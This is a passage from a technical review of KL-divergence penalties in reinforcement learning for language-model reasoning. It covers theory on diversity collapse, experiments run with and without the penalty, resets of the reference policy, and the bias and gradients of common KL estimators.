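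There is also a statistical argument for keeping the penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the penalty, a learner's total shortfall from the best policy can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This shortfall is measured in penalized reward, so the result does not show that a penalized model reaches higher accuracy sooner.

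Even with unlimited samples, a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. It writes one token at a time, so to match the filtered model it would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that the reference policy, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. Predicting that chance at every step is much harder than memorizing one correct response.

Dymetman argues that this difference makes a small β dangerous. Suppose a limited model can reach only two policies. The first puts 0.81 on A, 0.09 on B and 0.10 on wrong answers. The second puts 0.99 on A, nothing on B and 0.01 on wrong answers. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are 1.76 and 2.33 nats. At β = 0.2, the first has the higher penalized reward, 0.55 against 0.52. At β = 0.04, the second does, 0.90 against 0.83. The second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.16, because its nine-point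 advantage in accuracy then outweighs its larger penalty. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that as β shrinks, the reward term dominates the gradient update, even though the ideal target remains diverse.

Dymetman illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The base model produces a valid one 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot directly check whether the third matches the first. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six valid sequences, which got little probability in either case, hold about 49% of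 the filtered model's probability.

The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A model that conditions only on the previous token can cover at most three of the nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones. The policy in the same family that best covered the filtered model was valid only 39% of the time. But the model could have kept 000, 111 and 222. That mixture is fully valid and closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it has a higher penalized reward at every positive β. The narrowing from three sequences to one therefore came from the path that gradient ascent took.

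Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. A model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly also collapsed at small β, but starting it from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Lowering β gradually may therefore be safer than starting with a small β. In a different toy problem, however, with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO covered both regions at every positive β they tried. Dymetman presents his conclusion as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee, and judging by these two toy problems, whether it holds seems to depend on the problem and the starting point.

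### Answers and questions that share parameters

The simplified learner has a separate score for each answer, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Reinforcing one response therefore changes the probability of another by an amount that depends on how closely their gradients align. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this alignment on competition mathematics problems. It was substantially more positive between correct solutions that used the same method than between those that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Rewarding one correct solution can therefore lower the probability of another that uses a different method.

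They use this coupling to define strategies, which are groups of responses that tend to rise and fall together. They prove that GRPO, *DAPO*'s algorithm and a related method called GSPO eventually concentrate on one strategy per question with high probability, provided accuracy stays above 0% and below 100%. The proof requires a learning rate far below the clipping range and responses that are long but much shorter than the inverse of the learning rate. A separate theorem shows that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this concentration when the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β. That theorem doesn't apply to A and B, which earn the same reward. If one method succeeded 90% of the time and the other 80%, the optimum at β = 0.04 would multiply the ratio of the first method's probability to the second's by about 12.

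Sharing parameters across questions causes a different problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* for models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5 the threshold is about 82%. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. It should answer the first half and abstain on the second. Answering everything would lose about 1.5 points per question on average.

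The model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and $v$ is a score that starts at $v_0$. The gradient of the penalized objective for one question is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\big],$$

where $m$ is the expected score from answering. The term with β is the penalty's pull back toward the reference policy. Both terms carry the factor σ′(v), which equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) and vanishes as the probability of answering approaches zero. When heavy losses on the hard questions push down a score that all questions share, the easy questions go down with them. The pull toward the reference policy then fades along with the reward signal.

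A policy that refuses every question also has a small KL divergence from the reference policy. A reference policy that answers 88% of questions already refuses 12%, so the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats. The same calculation gives a small divergence for a policy that answers every question correctly, so a small divergence can lead to a good policy or a bad one.

Che and colleagues confirmed the collapse by training all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights on short factual questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model usually answered correctly. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Eventually, the measured reward gradient was zero and the penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In control runs that removed the reward signal from the hard questions,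 the model kept answering. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

The theory requires that answering everything loses points on average, that abstaining is a discrete choice, and that the questions share a readout with a bounded range. Che and colleagues show that the collapse does not happen when each question has a separate score. They built their training mixtures to meet the first condition and had the model use its first token to choose between answering and refusing, so refusals in free text remain untested. Ordinary mathematics training gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so the result does not apply to it directly. The penalty's pull fades in any softmax, because its gradient on an answer's score is proportional to that answer's probability. If training has nearly eliminated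 B, the penalty restores it very slowly. A KL penalty in the other direction, with the reference policy first, would keep pulling, because it grows without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero.

How much these results matter depends on how close training gets to convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a policy usually stays near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. A run that stops early may never approach the optimum of either objective, and its length and learning rate could matter more than whether β is 0 or 0.001. The theorems do not predict where a particular network will be after a few thousand steps or how much of B it will have lost, so answering those questions requires measuring diversity in trained models. Most of these results also assume a verifier that makes no mistakes, and verifier errors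 would be another reason to limit drift.

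## Experiments that trained the same model with and without the penalty

Experiments that trained the same model with and without a KL penalty have produced conflicting results. Two groups working on mathematics got better scores without it. Groups working on video questions and database queries found that training collapsed or stalled without it, and a group training models to use a computer terminal found advantages to both approaches. Most of the comparisons consist of two or three runs, published as curves rather than final scores. The six comparisons from 2025 and 2026 report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for some of the differences.

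### Mathematics runs that did well without the penalty

The earliest result predates DeepSeek-R1 by almost a year. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts the model near the end of a correct solution and moves the starting point back during training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method still performed well at β = 0, whereas earlier research had found that models could collapse without the penalty. The partly written solutions, which ordinary RLVR does not provide, may have helped. Early in training, the model had only a few steps left to write, so it had little opportunity to drift away from sensible text.

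Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model in three separate runs. One run had the KL penalty in the loss, as in GRPO, another had it subtracted from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, and the third had no penalty. They compared the runs by average accuracy on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test rather than by training reward, because subtracting the penalty changes what the reward measures. The run with no penalty had the highest average accuracy, and its responses grew the longest.

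KL divergence adds up over tokens, which explains part of the effect on length. Hu and colleagues configured PPO so that each token's advantage includes every later penalty. A penalty in the reward therefore gives the model an incentive to keep its reasoning short. A penalty in the loss does not create this incentive if the trainer averages it over tokens.

The paper does not give β for either penalized run, so the result is hard to apply elsewhere. In the earlier example of a solution that accumulates 50 nats, a penalty in the reward would subtract 0.05 from a reward of 1 at β = 0.001, but 5 at β = 0.1. A failure at the higher value would be poor evidence against using the lower one. The paper also gives final scores only for the unpenalized model, which reached 17.9% on AIME 2024 and 81.4% on MATH500, a 500-question sample of the MATH benchmark. The curves show which run did best, but readers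 can only estimate the margin.

An appendix reports a similar result for a Llama 3.1 model already trained on examples of long reasoning, so the benefit may not be limited to base models. However, those runs also varied another PPO setting, and the paper again shows only curves.

The settings in the main runs made drift less dangerous. Each update used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 questions, all generated by the current policy, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues updated the policy several times per batch, and the training reward was lower.

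In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI compared two runs that differed only in β. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and that could already reason at length. They trained it in stages with rising limits on response length. The first stage used β = 0.001. They then ran the second stage, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens, twice from the same checkpoint, once with β = 0.001 and once with β = 0.

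With the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy fell rapidly toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving significantly. Without it, the model stayed away from the reference policy and its score kept improving. He et al. therefore set β to zero in every training stage for the models they released.

A pull this strong is surprising because, at β = 0.001, the penalty for one nat of KL divergence is a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer, and an ideal optimizer would hardly respond to that. This may be partly because the first stage had changed the model in ways that the second stage no longer rewarded. In another run, He and colleagues found that training under an 8,000-token limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy at a 32,000-token limit stayed about the same. Much of the distance from the reference policy may therefore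 have come from shorter answers. Once the limit doubled, short answers were rewarded less, and even a weak penalty could have pulled the model back toward longer ones.

He and colleagues did not test this explanation. They kept the original distilled model as the reference policy. Replacing it with the checkpoint from the end of the first stage would have shown whether the obstacle was the penalty itself or its outdated reference.

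Both second-stage runs also used an entropy bonus to prevent entropy collapse. The bonus switched on whenever the entropy of the model's outputs fell below 0.2. Its coefficient rose by 0.005 per step while entropy was below that target and fell by the same amount when entropy was above it. One of the original purposes of the KL penalty was to keep outputs varied, and the run without the penalty still had the entropy bonus to do this.

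An entropy bonus can substitute for the KL penalty, but its coefficient needs careful tuning. When the same group tested fixed entropy bonuses, coefficients of 0.0005 and above eventually made entropy rise sharply until the model collapsed, while a coefficient of 0.0001 let entropy fall toward zero. An entropy bonus can also reward gibberish, as Ziegler and colleagues had found, whereas a KL penalty favours only the variety that the reference policy already had.

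The AIME curve is also noisier than the KL curve. Each point averages eight attempts at 30 questions, so at an accuracy of 60% the random error from sampling alone could be as large as 3 points. The steep fall in KL is better supported than the AIME finding, but it concerns a penalty that still used the same starting model as its reference after the task changed.

### Runs that collapsed or stalled without it

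Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video. They trained it on more than 100,000 questions about filmed rooms, such as how many objects of one kind a room contains or how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without the KL penalty (β = 0), but setting β to only 0.0001 prevented this. They suggested that the nature of the task might explain the collapse.

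Their evidence is a plot of a single reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Only the 2-billion-parameter model was trained with prompts that asked for these tags, so the plot must come from that model. But their best 2-billion-parameter model was trained without a format reward, using a plain prompt that asked for a short answer. It averaged 35.4% on the test, against 31.2% for the better of the two versions that used tags and 23.3% before training. The collapse therefore occurred in a configuration they did not end up choosing, and the plot does not show whether the best one needed the penalty.

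The training method may also have contributed to the collapse. Liao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the smaller model. That is ten times the rate Hu and colleagues used, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate. A lower rate might also have prevented the collapse, but Liao and colleagues don't report trying one.

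It is also unclear how such a small penalty could stabilize training. At β = 0.0001, the policy would have to diverge from the reference policy by 10,000 nats before the penalty equalled the reward for one correct answer. One possibility is that the usual estimate of KL divergence becomes very large for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference policy, which would make the penalty far stronger in a collapsing run than its coefficient suggests.

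In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm removing the penalty did. At the bank JPMorganChase, they trained Google's Gemma 4 models to turn questions into database queries. The model can run a draft query, inspect the result and correct its work over up to eight turns. Just over half of the maximum reward depends on whether the final query returns the right rows, and the rest comes from smaller signals such as naming the correct tables.

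One experiment compared training Gemma 4 E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters) without the KL penalty (β = 0) to training it with a schedule that set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and accuracy was still rising after step 100.

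On 1,534 test questions, the run with a scheduled penalty scored 2.09 points higher than the run without one when given a single answer per question, and 1.96 points higher with a majority vote over 16 attempts. Training with the scheduled penalty raised single-answer accuracy from 65.12% to 68.45%. Subtracting the 2.09 points implies that the run without a penalty reached about 66.4%, so it improved only a little over a third as much.

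The gap is about 32 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test questions, and variation between training runs would add to that, so a 2-point difference is suggestive but could shrink or disappear if the experiment were repeated. Kakkar and colleagues also write that the schedule gave the best results with the 31-billion-parameter model, but they report no scores for that model at β = 0. That model's entropy was already low at the start (0.17) and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 despite the schedule.

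After step 80 the scheduled run had no KL penalty either, so its improvement past step 100 happened without any pull toward the reference policy. If the schedule caused that improvement, it did so by leaving the model with more varied outputs when the penalty ended. This agrees with Dymetman's toy experiment on starting from a moderate β. But Kakkar and colleagues had no run with a constant positive β, so it is unclear whether lowering the penalty was better than keeping it.

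A third comparison measured only entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same distilled family that Skywork used. It compared plain GRPO at β = 0 with versions that added a KL penalty (β = 0.0001), *DAPO*'s higher upper clipping limit or an adaptive entropy bonus. Entropy dropped sharply early in the plain run, and each addition reduced the drop to some degree.

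The paper adopts the penalty and the higher clipping limit together but does not compare that combination with the higher limit alone, so the extra benefit of the penalty is unknown. It also gives no benchmark scores for the entropy comparison, and higher entropy does not guarantee better learning. In another of its experiments, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy without improving the results.

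### A milder collapse at a lower reward

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B to complete tasks through a computer terminal. The tasks often took more than 20 steps. Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after training step 300 of a planned 500. In the first version of the paper, they report that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward compared with training without it. They chose β = 0.

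The report of this test is one sentence that omits the value of β and the size of both effects. The reward it mentions is also a different measure from a score on a separate test. The finding is still useful because both effects appeared in the same project, with the same model and task.

The choice of β = 0 made sense given how Ivison and colleagues selected their final model. They evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that scored highest on a development benchmark. A collapse after step 300 therefore wastes computation but doesn't harm the final model, because an earlier checkpoint is available. This means a run that improves quickly and then collapses can beat a stable run that improves slowly. The tradeoff would be different for a developer who needed to train for thousands of steps, and Ivison and colleagues expected longer runs to improve performance significantly.

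They also used other methods to reduce instability. They thought one cause of the collapses was that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. They kept the model's final layer in higher numerical precision and replaced GRPO with a variant that ignores tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. They also sampled 32 responses per task, which made training more stable than sampling 8. These measures address the suspected causes more directly than a penalty for moving away from the original model.

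Qwen 3.5 9B already follows instructions, and Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, had thought the penalty could still be useful for such models. Here the penalty improved stability but not reward.

### Moving the reference policy during training

The NVIDIA researchers also saw a fixed reference policy become an obstacle, but they responded by replacing it. *Scaling Up RL* describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training progressed, the KL term could dominate the loss, and policy updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers performed what they called a hard reset, copying the current policy into the reference policy and clearing the optimizer's stored data about past gradients.

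After a reset, the KL divergence starts again from zero, and the penalty pulls the model toward its recent self. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, this is the repeated procedure that Shu and colleagues describe, and the policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,n\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. This is the same policy that a single round with coefficient $\beta/n$ would produce. With a 10% initial success rate and β = 1, one round raises success to 23%, two rounds raise it to 45% and four raise it to 86%. Resets thus turn a limit on the total distance into a limit on how far the model can move between resets, and after enough of them the original model has little influence.

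When the researchers extended the first run without resetting anything, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. Validation scores continued to improve when they instead reset the reference policy and the optimizer and resumed with the same settings. The paper includes no run that reset only one of the two, so resetting the optimizer alone might have been enough.

Later resets are harder to interpret because the researchers often changed something else in the same period. They added instruction-following problems, penalized responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of responses per question and, in the last run, extended the length limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the starting model on mathematics and 13.9 points higher on programming. These gains show that a penalty with resets is compatible with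 long training, but without a run of similar length at β = 0, they don't show whether the penalty was necessary.

The penalty alone did not keep the runs stable either. The first run deteriorated with β at 0.0001, and in other runs the KL divergence rose suddenly while scores stopped improving. A coefficient this small evidently let the policy move far from the reference model.

In both the Skywork and NVIDIA projects, which used models from the same family, a penalty tied to the original model hindered training in its later stages. Skywork removed the penalty and NVIDIA updated the reference policy, but neither group tested the other's solution. A third option is a schedule like the one in *RETOOLSQL*, which lets the reference policy go out of date but lowers β until that no longer matters.

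### Possible explanations for the conflicting results

The comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Starting model | Penalty compared with β = 0 | Updates per batch | Result at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Not given | 1 | Higher average score, longer responses |
| He and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.001 | 2 | AIME 2024 score kept improving |
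| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.0001 | Not given | Format reward collapsed |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | 1 | Entropy fell faster, accuracy 2.09 points lower |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 0.0001 | 4 | Entropy fell faster |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | "Small" | Responses up to 4 steps old | Higher reward, more severe collapse |

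In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA researchers attribute the disagreement to the starting model. Like Lambert, they accept removing the penalty for base models but would keep it for a model that already reasons well. The Skywork result counts against this as a general rule, because removing the penalty helped even though He and colleagues started from a model that reasoned well. The Llama result in Hu and colleagues' appendix also counts against it.

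Model size fits the pattern better. The three models that lost entropy or collapsed at β = 0 had between 1.5 billion and about 4 billion parameters, and the models that scored better without the penalty had 7 billion or more. But Hu and colleagues also trained base models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters without a penalty, and both improved steadily, so small models evidently do not always need one. With so few comparisons, the apparent effect of size could easily come from another difference between the projects.

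The evidence for off-policy training as a cause of entropy collapse is stronger. He and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch in runs that had neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. With one update, entropy declined gradually and test performance kept improving. With two or four, entropy soon fell to very low values and performance stopped improving consistently. The NVIDIA researchers used four updates per batch, so the entropy collapse in their unpenalized run may have come largely from training on responses that the current policy had not generated. If so, the penalty addressed a problem that fewer updates might have prevented.

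The database experiment does not fit this explanation, because Kakkar and colleagues updated the model only once per batch and entropy still collapsed. With a single update, the higher upper clipping limit in their recipe could do little to preserve entropy either. The penalty may have mattered more there because nothing else was preserving entropy. Yet Hu and colleagues also made one update per batch, used no entropy bonus and reported stable training. Their batches were much larger (8,192 responses against 192), but He and colleagues found that varying batch size between 256 and 1,024 responses had no significant effect on entropy.

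Timing explains more of the pattern. In the database and NVIDIA experiments, the penalty helped early, while entropy was falling fastest. In the Skywork and NVIDIA projects, it did harm later, when the reference policy was out of date. A penalty could therefore help for the first few dozen steps and do harm after several hundred, so a study's result would depend on when the researchers measured the effect. The terminal experiments are an exception, because their collapses came late and the penalty still made them milder.

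The task probably matters too. The two groups that got better scores without the penalty trained on questions, mostly in mathematics, that the model answered in a single response. Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased once a task required more than ten turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. Results may not carry over even from one set of mathematics problems to another. With the same fixed entropy bonus, He and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily on one set and rise on another.

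Some of the conflict also comes from what the experiments measured. The evidence against the penalty is mainly benchmark scores and rewards, while most of the evidence for it is about entropy or the format of responses. A penalty can preserve entropy and slow the growth of scores in the same run, and the terminal experiments suggest that this kind of trade-off occurs. Only Kakkar and colleagues report both entropy and accuracy, and in their experiment both results supported an early penalty.

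An experiment to separate these explanations would not need much compute. It could compare β = 0 with penalties of 0.0001 and 0.001, test each penalty with both a fixed and a periodically refreshed reference policy, and run each combination with one and with four updates per batch. That makes ten settings, or 30 runs with three random seeds each. Liao and colleagues used 120 GPU-hours to train their 2-billion-parameter model, so 30 runs of that size would take 3,600 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what NVIDIA used to train one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

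## How the penalty is estimated, and whether the estimate was at fault

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, so training code can't compute it exactly and instead estimates it from the tokens the model sampled. GRPO's usual estimate is correct on average, but minimizing that estimate does not apply the penalty that the formula describes. Some experiments that counted against the KL penalty may therefore have tested a distorted version of it.

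### Three estimators

Even a single token's divergence involves the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory, so trainers usually look only at the token the model sampled. Let $\delta=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

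$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the expression averaged in the definition of KL divergence. It is right on average but noisy, and it is often negative even though the divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. The third, $k_3$, adds $\delta-1$ to $k_1$. This extra term averages zero under the policy because $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\delta(y)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=1$, so $k_3$ is also right on average, and it is never negative.

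The question with three possible answers, whose KL divergence is 0.20 nats, shows the difference:

| Sampled answer | Reference | Policy | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times that value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, $k_2$ was off by 25% and $k_3$ was still unbiased, so he concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better. His post is about approximating the value of the divergence, for example to monitor a training run, but GRPO later put $k_3$ in its loss.

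$k_3$ can also lose its advantage when the policy is much narrower than the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* with two normal distributions whose true divergence was 1.13. In each of four trials of 10,000 samples, $k_1$ averaged 1.13, while $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98 because its variance was infinite. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy, so this case is relevant to training.

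### Reward placement and loss placement

Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, and adding it to the loss, as in GRPO, lead to different updates. The divergence depends on the weights in two ways, because changing them changes both the estimate for each response and how often the model samples that response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla k(y)]}_{\text{loss placement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{reward placement}}.$$

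When the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first term of the gradient. Putting the estimate in the reward treats it as a fixed number and gives only the second. With $k_1$, the first term averages zero, so putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise. Although $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the penalty, putting it in the loss gives the gradient $-\log\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same correct gradient that $k_1$ gives in the reward.

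With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is $(1-\delta)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that its average is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. This average comes entirely from the term $\delta-1$, which Schulman had added only to reduce variance.

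We can calculate the average push on each of the three answers for a simple learner with one adjustable score per answer:

| Estimator and placement | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss (intended) | −0.21 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

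The policy has raised the first answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.80, so a penalty should lower it again. But with $k_3$ in the reward, training raises it further, because $k_3$ is largest for answers that have become rare, and subtracting it from their reward makes them rarer still.

The opposite direction also leads to a different final policy. For a penalty with the reference policy first, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

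$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the reference policy gives 90% of its probability to wrong answers. At β = 0.04, this optimum leaves 3.6% on wrong answers, while the intended one leaves about 10⁻¹⁰. At β = 0.001 it leaves only 0.09%. So the $k_3$ loss can cap accuracy at *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient, but the cap hardly matters at DeepSeek-R1's.

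These calculations treat a response as a single choice, but a trainer applies the loss to each token. Tang and Munos point out that a loss on individual tokens ignores how each token affects the divergence of later ones. Putting the penalty in the reward can include this effect by penalizing each token for the divergence that follows it. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that including it is a disadvantage for long reasoning, even though it gives the correct gradient for the whole response, and recommend a corrected token-level loss instead. Their argument fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the run without a penalty produced the longest responses.

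### Rare tokens and DeepSeek's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek's report on a model released in December 2025, describes how the $k_3$ loss can destabilize training. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.001 under the current policy, so δ = 100. If the model samples this token, the $k_3$ loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 99, whereas the intended penalty would use a weight of ln 100, or about 4.6.

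At β = 0.04, the push is 3.96, more than twice the advantage of the only successful response in a group of four. Clipping does not limit it, because GRPO's KL term is outside the clipped part of the objective. At β = 0.001, the push is only 0.1, but it grows in proportion to δ without limit.

When the current policy generates the responses, the token appears once in a thousand draws, so the average push before multiplying by β is 0.001 × 99 = 0.099, still more than 20 times the intended 0.0046. If the sampling policy gave the token a probability of 0.01, the token appears ten times as often and the average push rises to 0.99. The sampling and current policies can differ because of several updates on one batch, old responses or a mismatch between generation and training software. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates, worsening samples and unstable training to these large weights.

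The correction multiplies $k_3$ by $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio that PPO already computes. For a single token, with the preceding text held fixed, the sampling probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho\,k_3]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}k_3(y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,k_3(y)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left side now equals the intended divergence for every setting of the weights, so its gradient is also correct. Differentiating the product for one sample shows how the large weight disappears:

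$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,\big[k_3+(1-\delta)\big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta=-\rho\log\delta\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

In the example, $k_3$ is 94.4 and $1-\delta$ is −99, so their sum is −4.6. Multiplying by ρ = 0.1 gives −0.46. The token appears in 1% of draws, so the average push is 0.0046, as intended.

The ratio matters even when a trainer makes only one update per batch. It then equals 1, but its derivative is not zero and provides the part of the gradient that the plain $k_3$ loss lacks. Code that treats the ratio as a constant would lose that part. The correction still leaves some error off-policy, because the text before each token also came from the sampling policy. Correcting for that would require multiplying the ratios of all earlier tokens, and the product becomes very noisy in long responses.

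*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had identified the missing ratio in GRPO months earlier. Using $k_2$ in the loss also requires an off-policy correction, although *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the bias of $k_2$ is generally smaller. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not report scores with and without its correction, so evidence that a better estimator improves training has to come from other work.

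### Training with different estimators

The broadest comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of the MATH benchmark, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They put $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss and used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In these runs, the current policy generated every response.

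The results largely match the theory. With $k_1$ in the loss, the stable Qwen runs performed like runs with no penalty, but some Qwen runs and most Llama runs became unstable. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse. A more specific cause may be that $k_3$ in the reward can drive the policy away from the reference, as shown in the table of pushes.

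The other two versions, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, trained stably. At β = 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward, which is the correct version, scored higher than the other. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

This comparison changes both the gradient and the placement, but another experiment helps separate their effects. Shah and colleagues put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient and makes it correct with either estimator. At β = 0.1, all versions with correct gradients performed similarly during training and beat the version with $k_3$ only in the loss. This is good evidence that the wrong gradient lowered the scores.

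Even with the gradient corrected by putting $k_1$ in the reward, weaker penalties (lower values of β) still gave higher scores. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best.

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators with an unpenalized run on benchmarks. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 mathematics problems, making one update per batch and placing each estimator in the loss with β = 0.5. The table gives average scores in percent:

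| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

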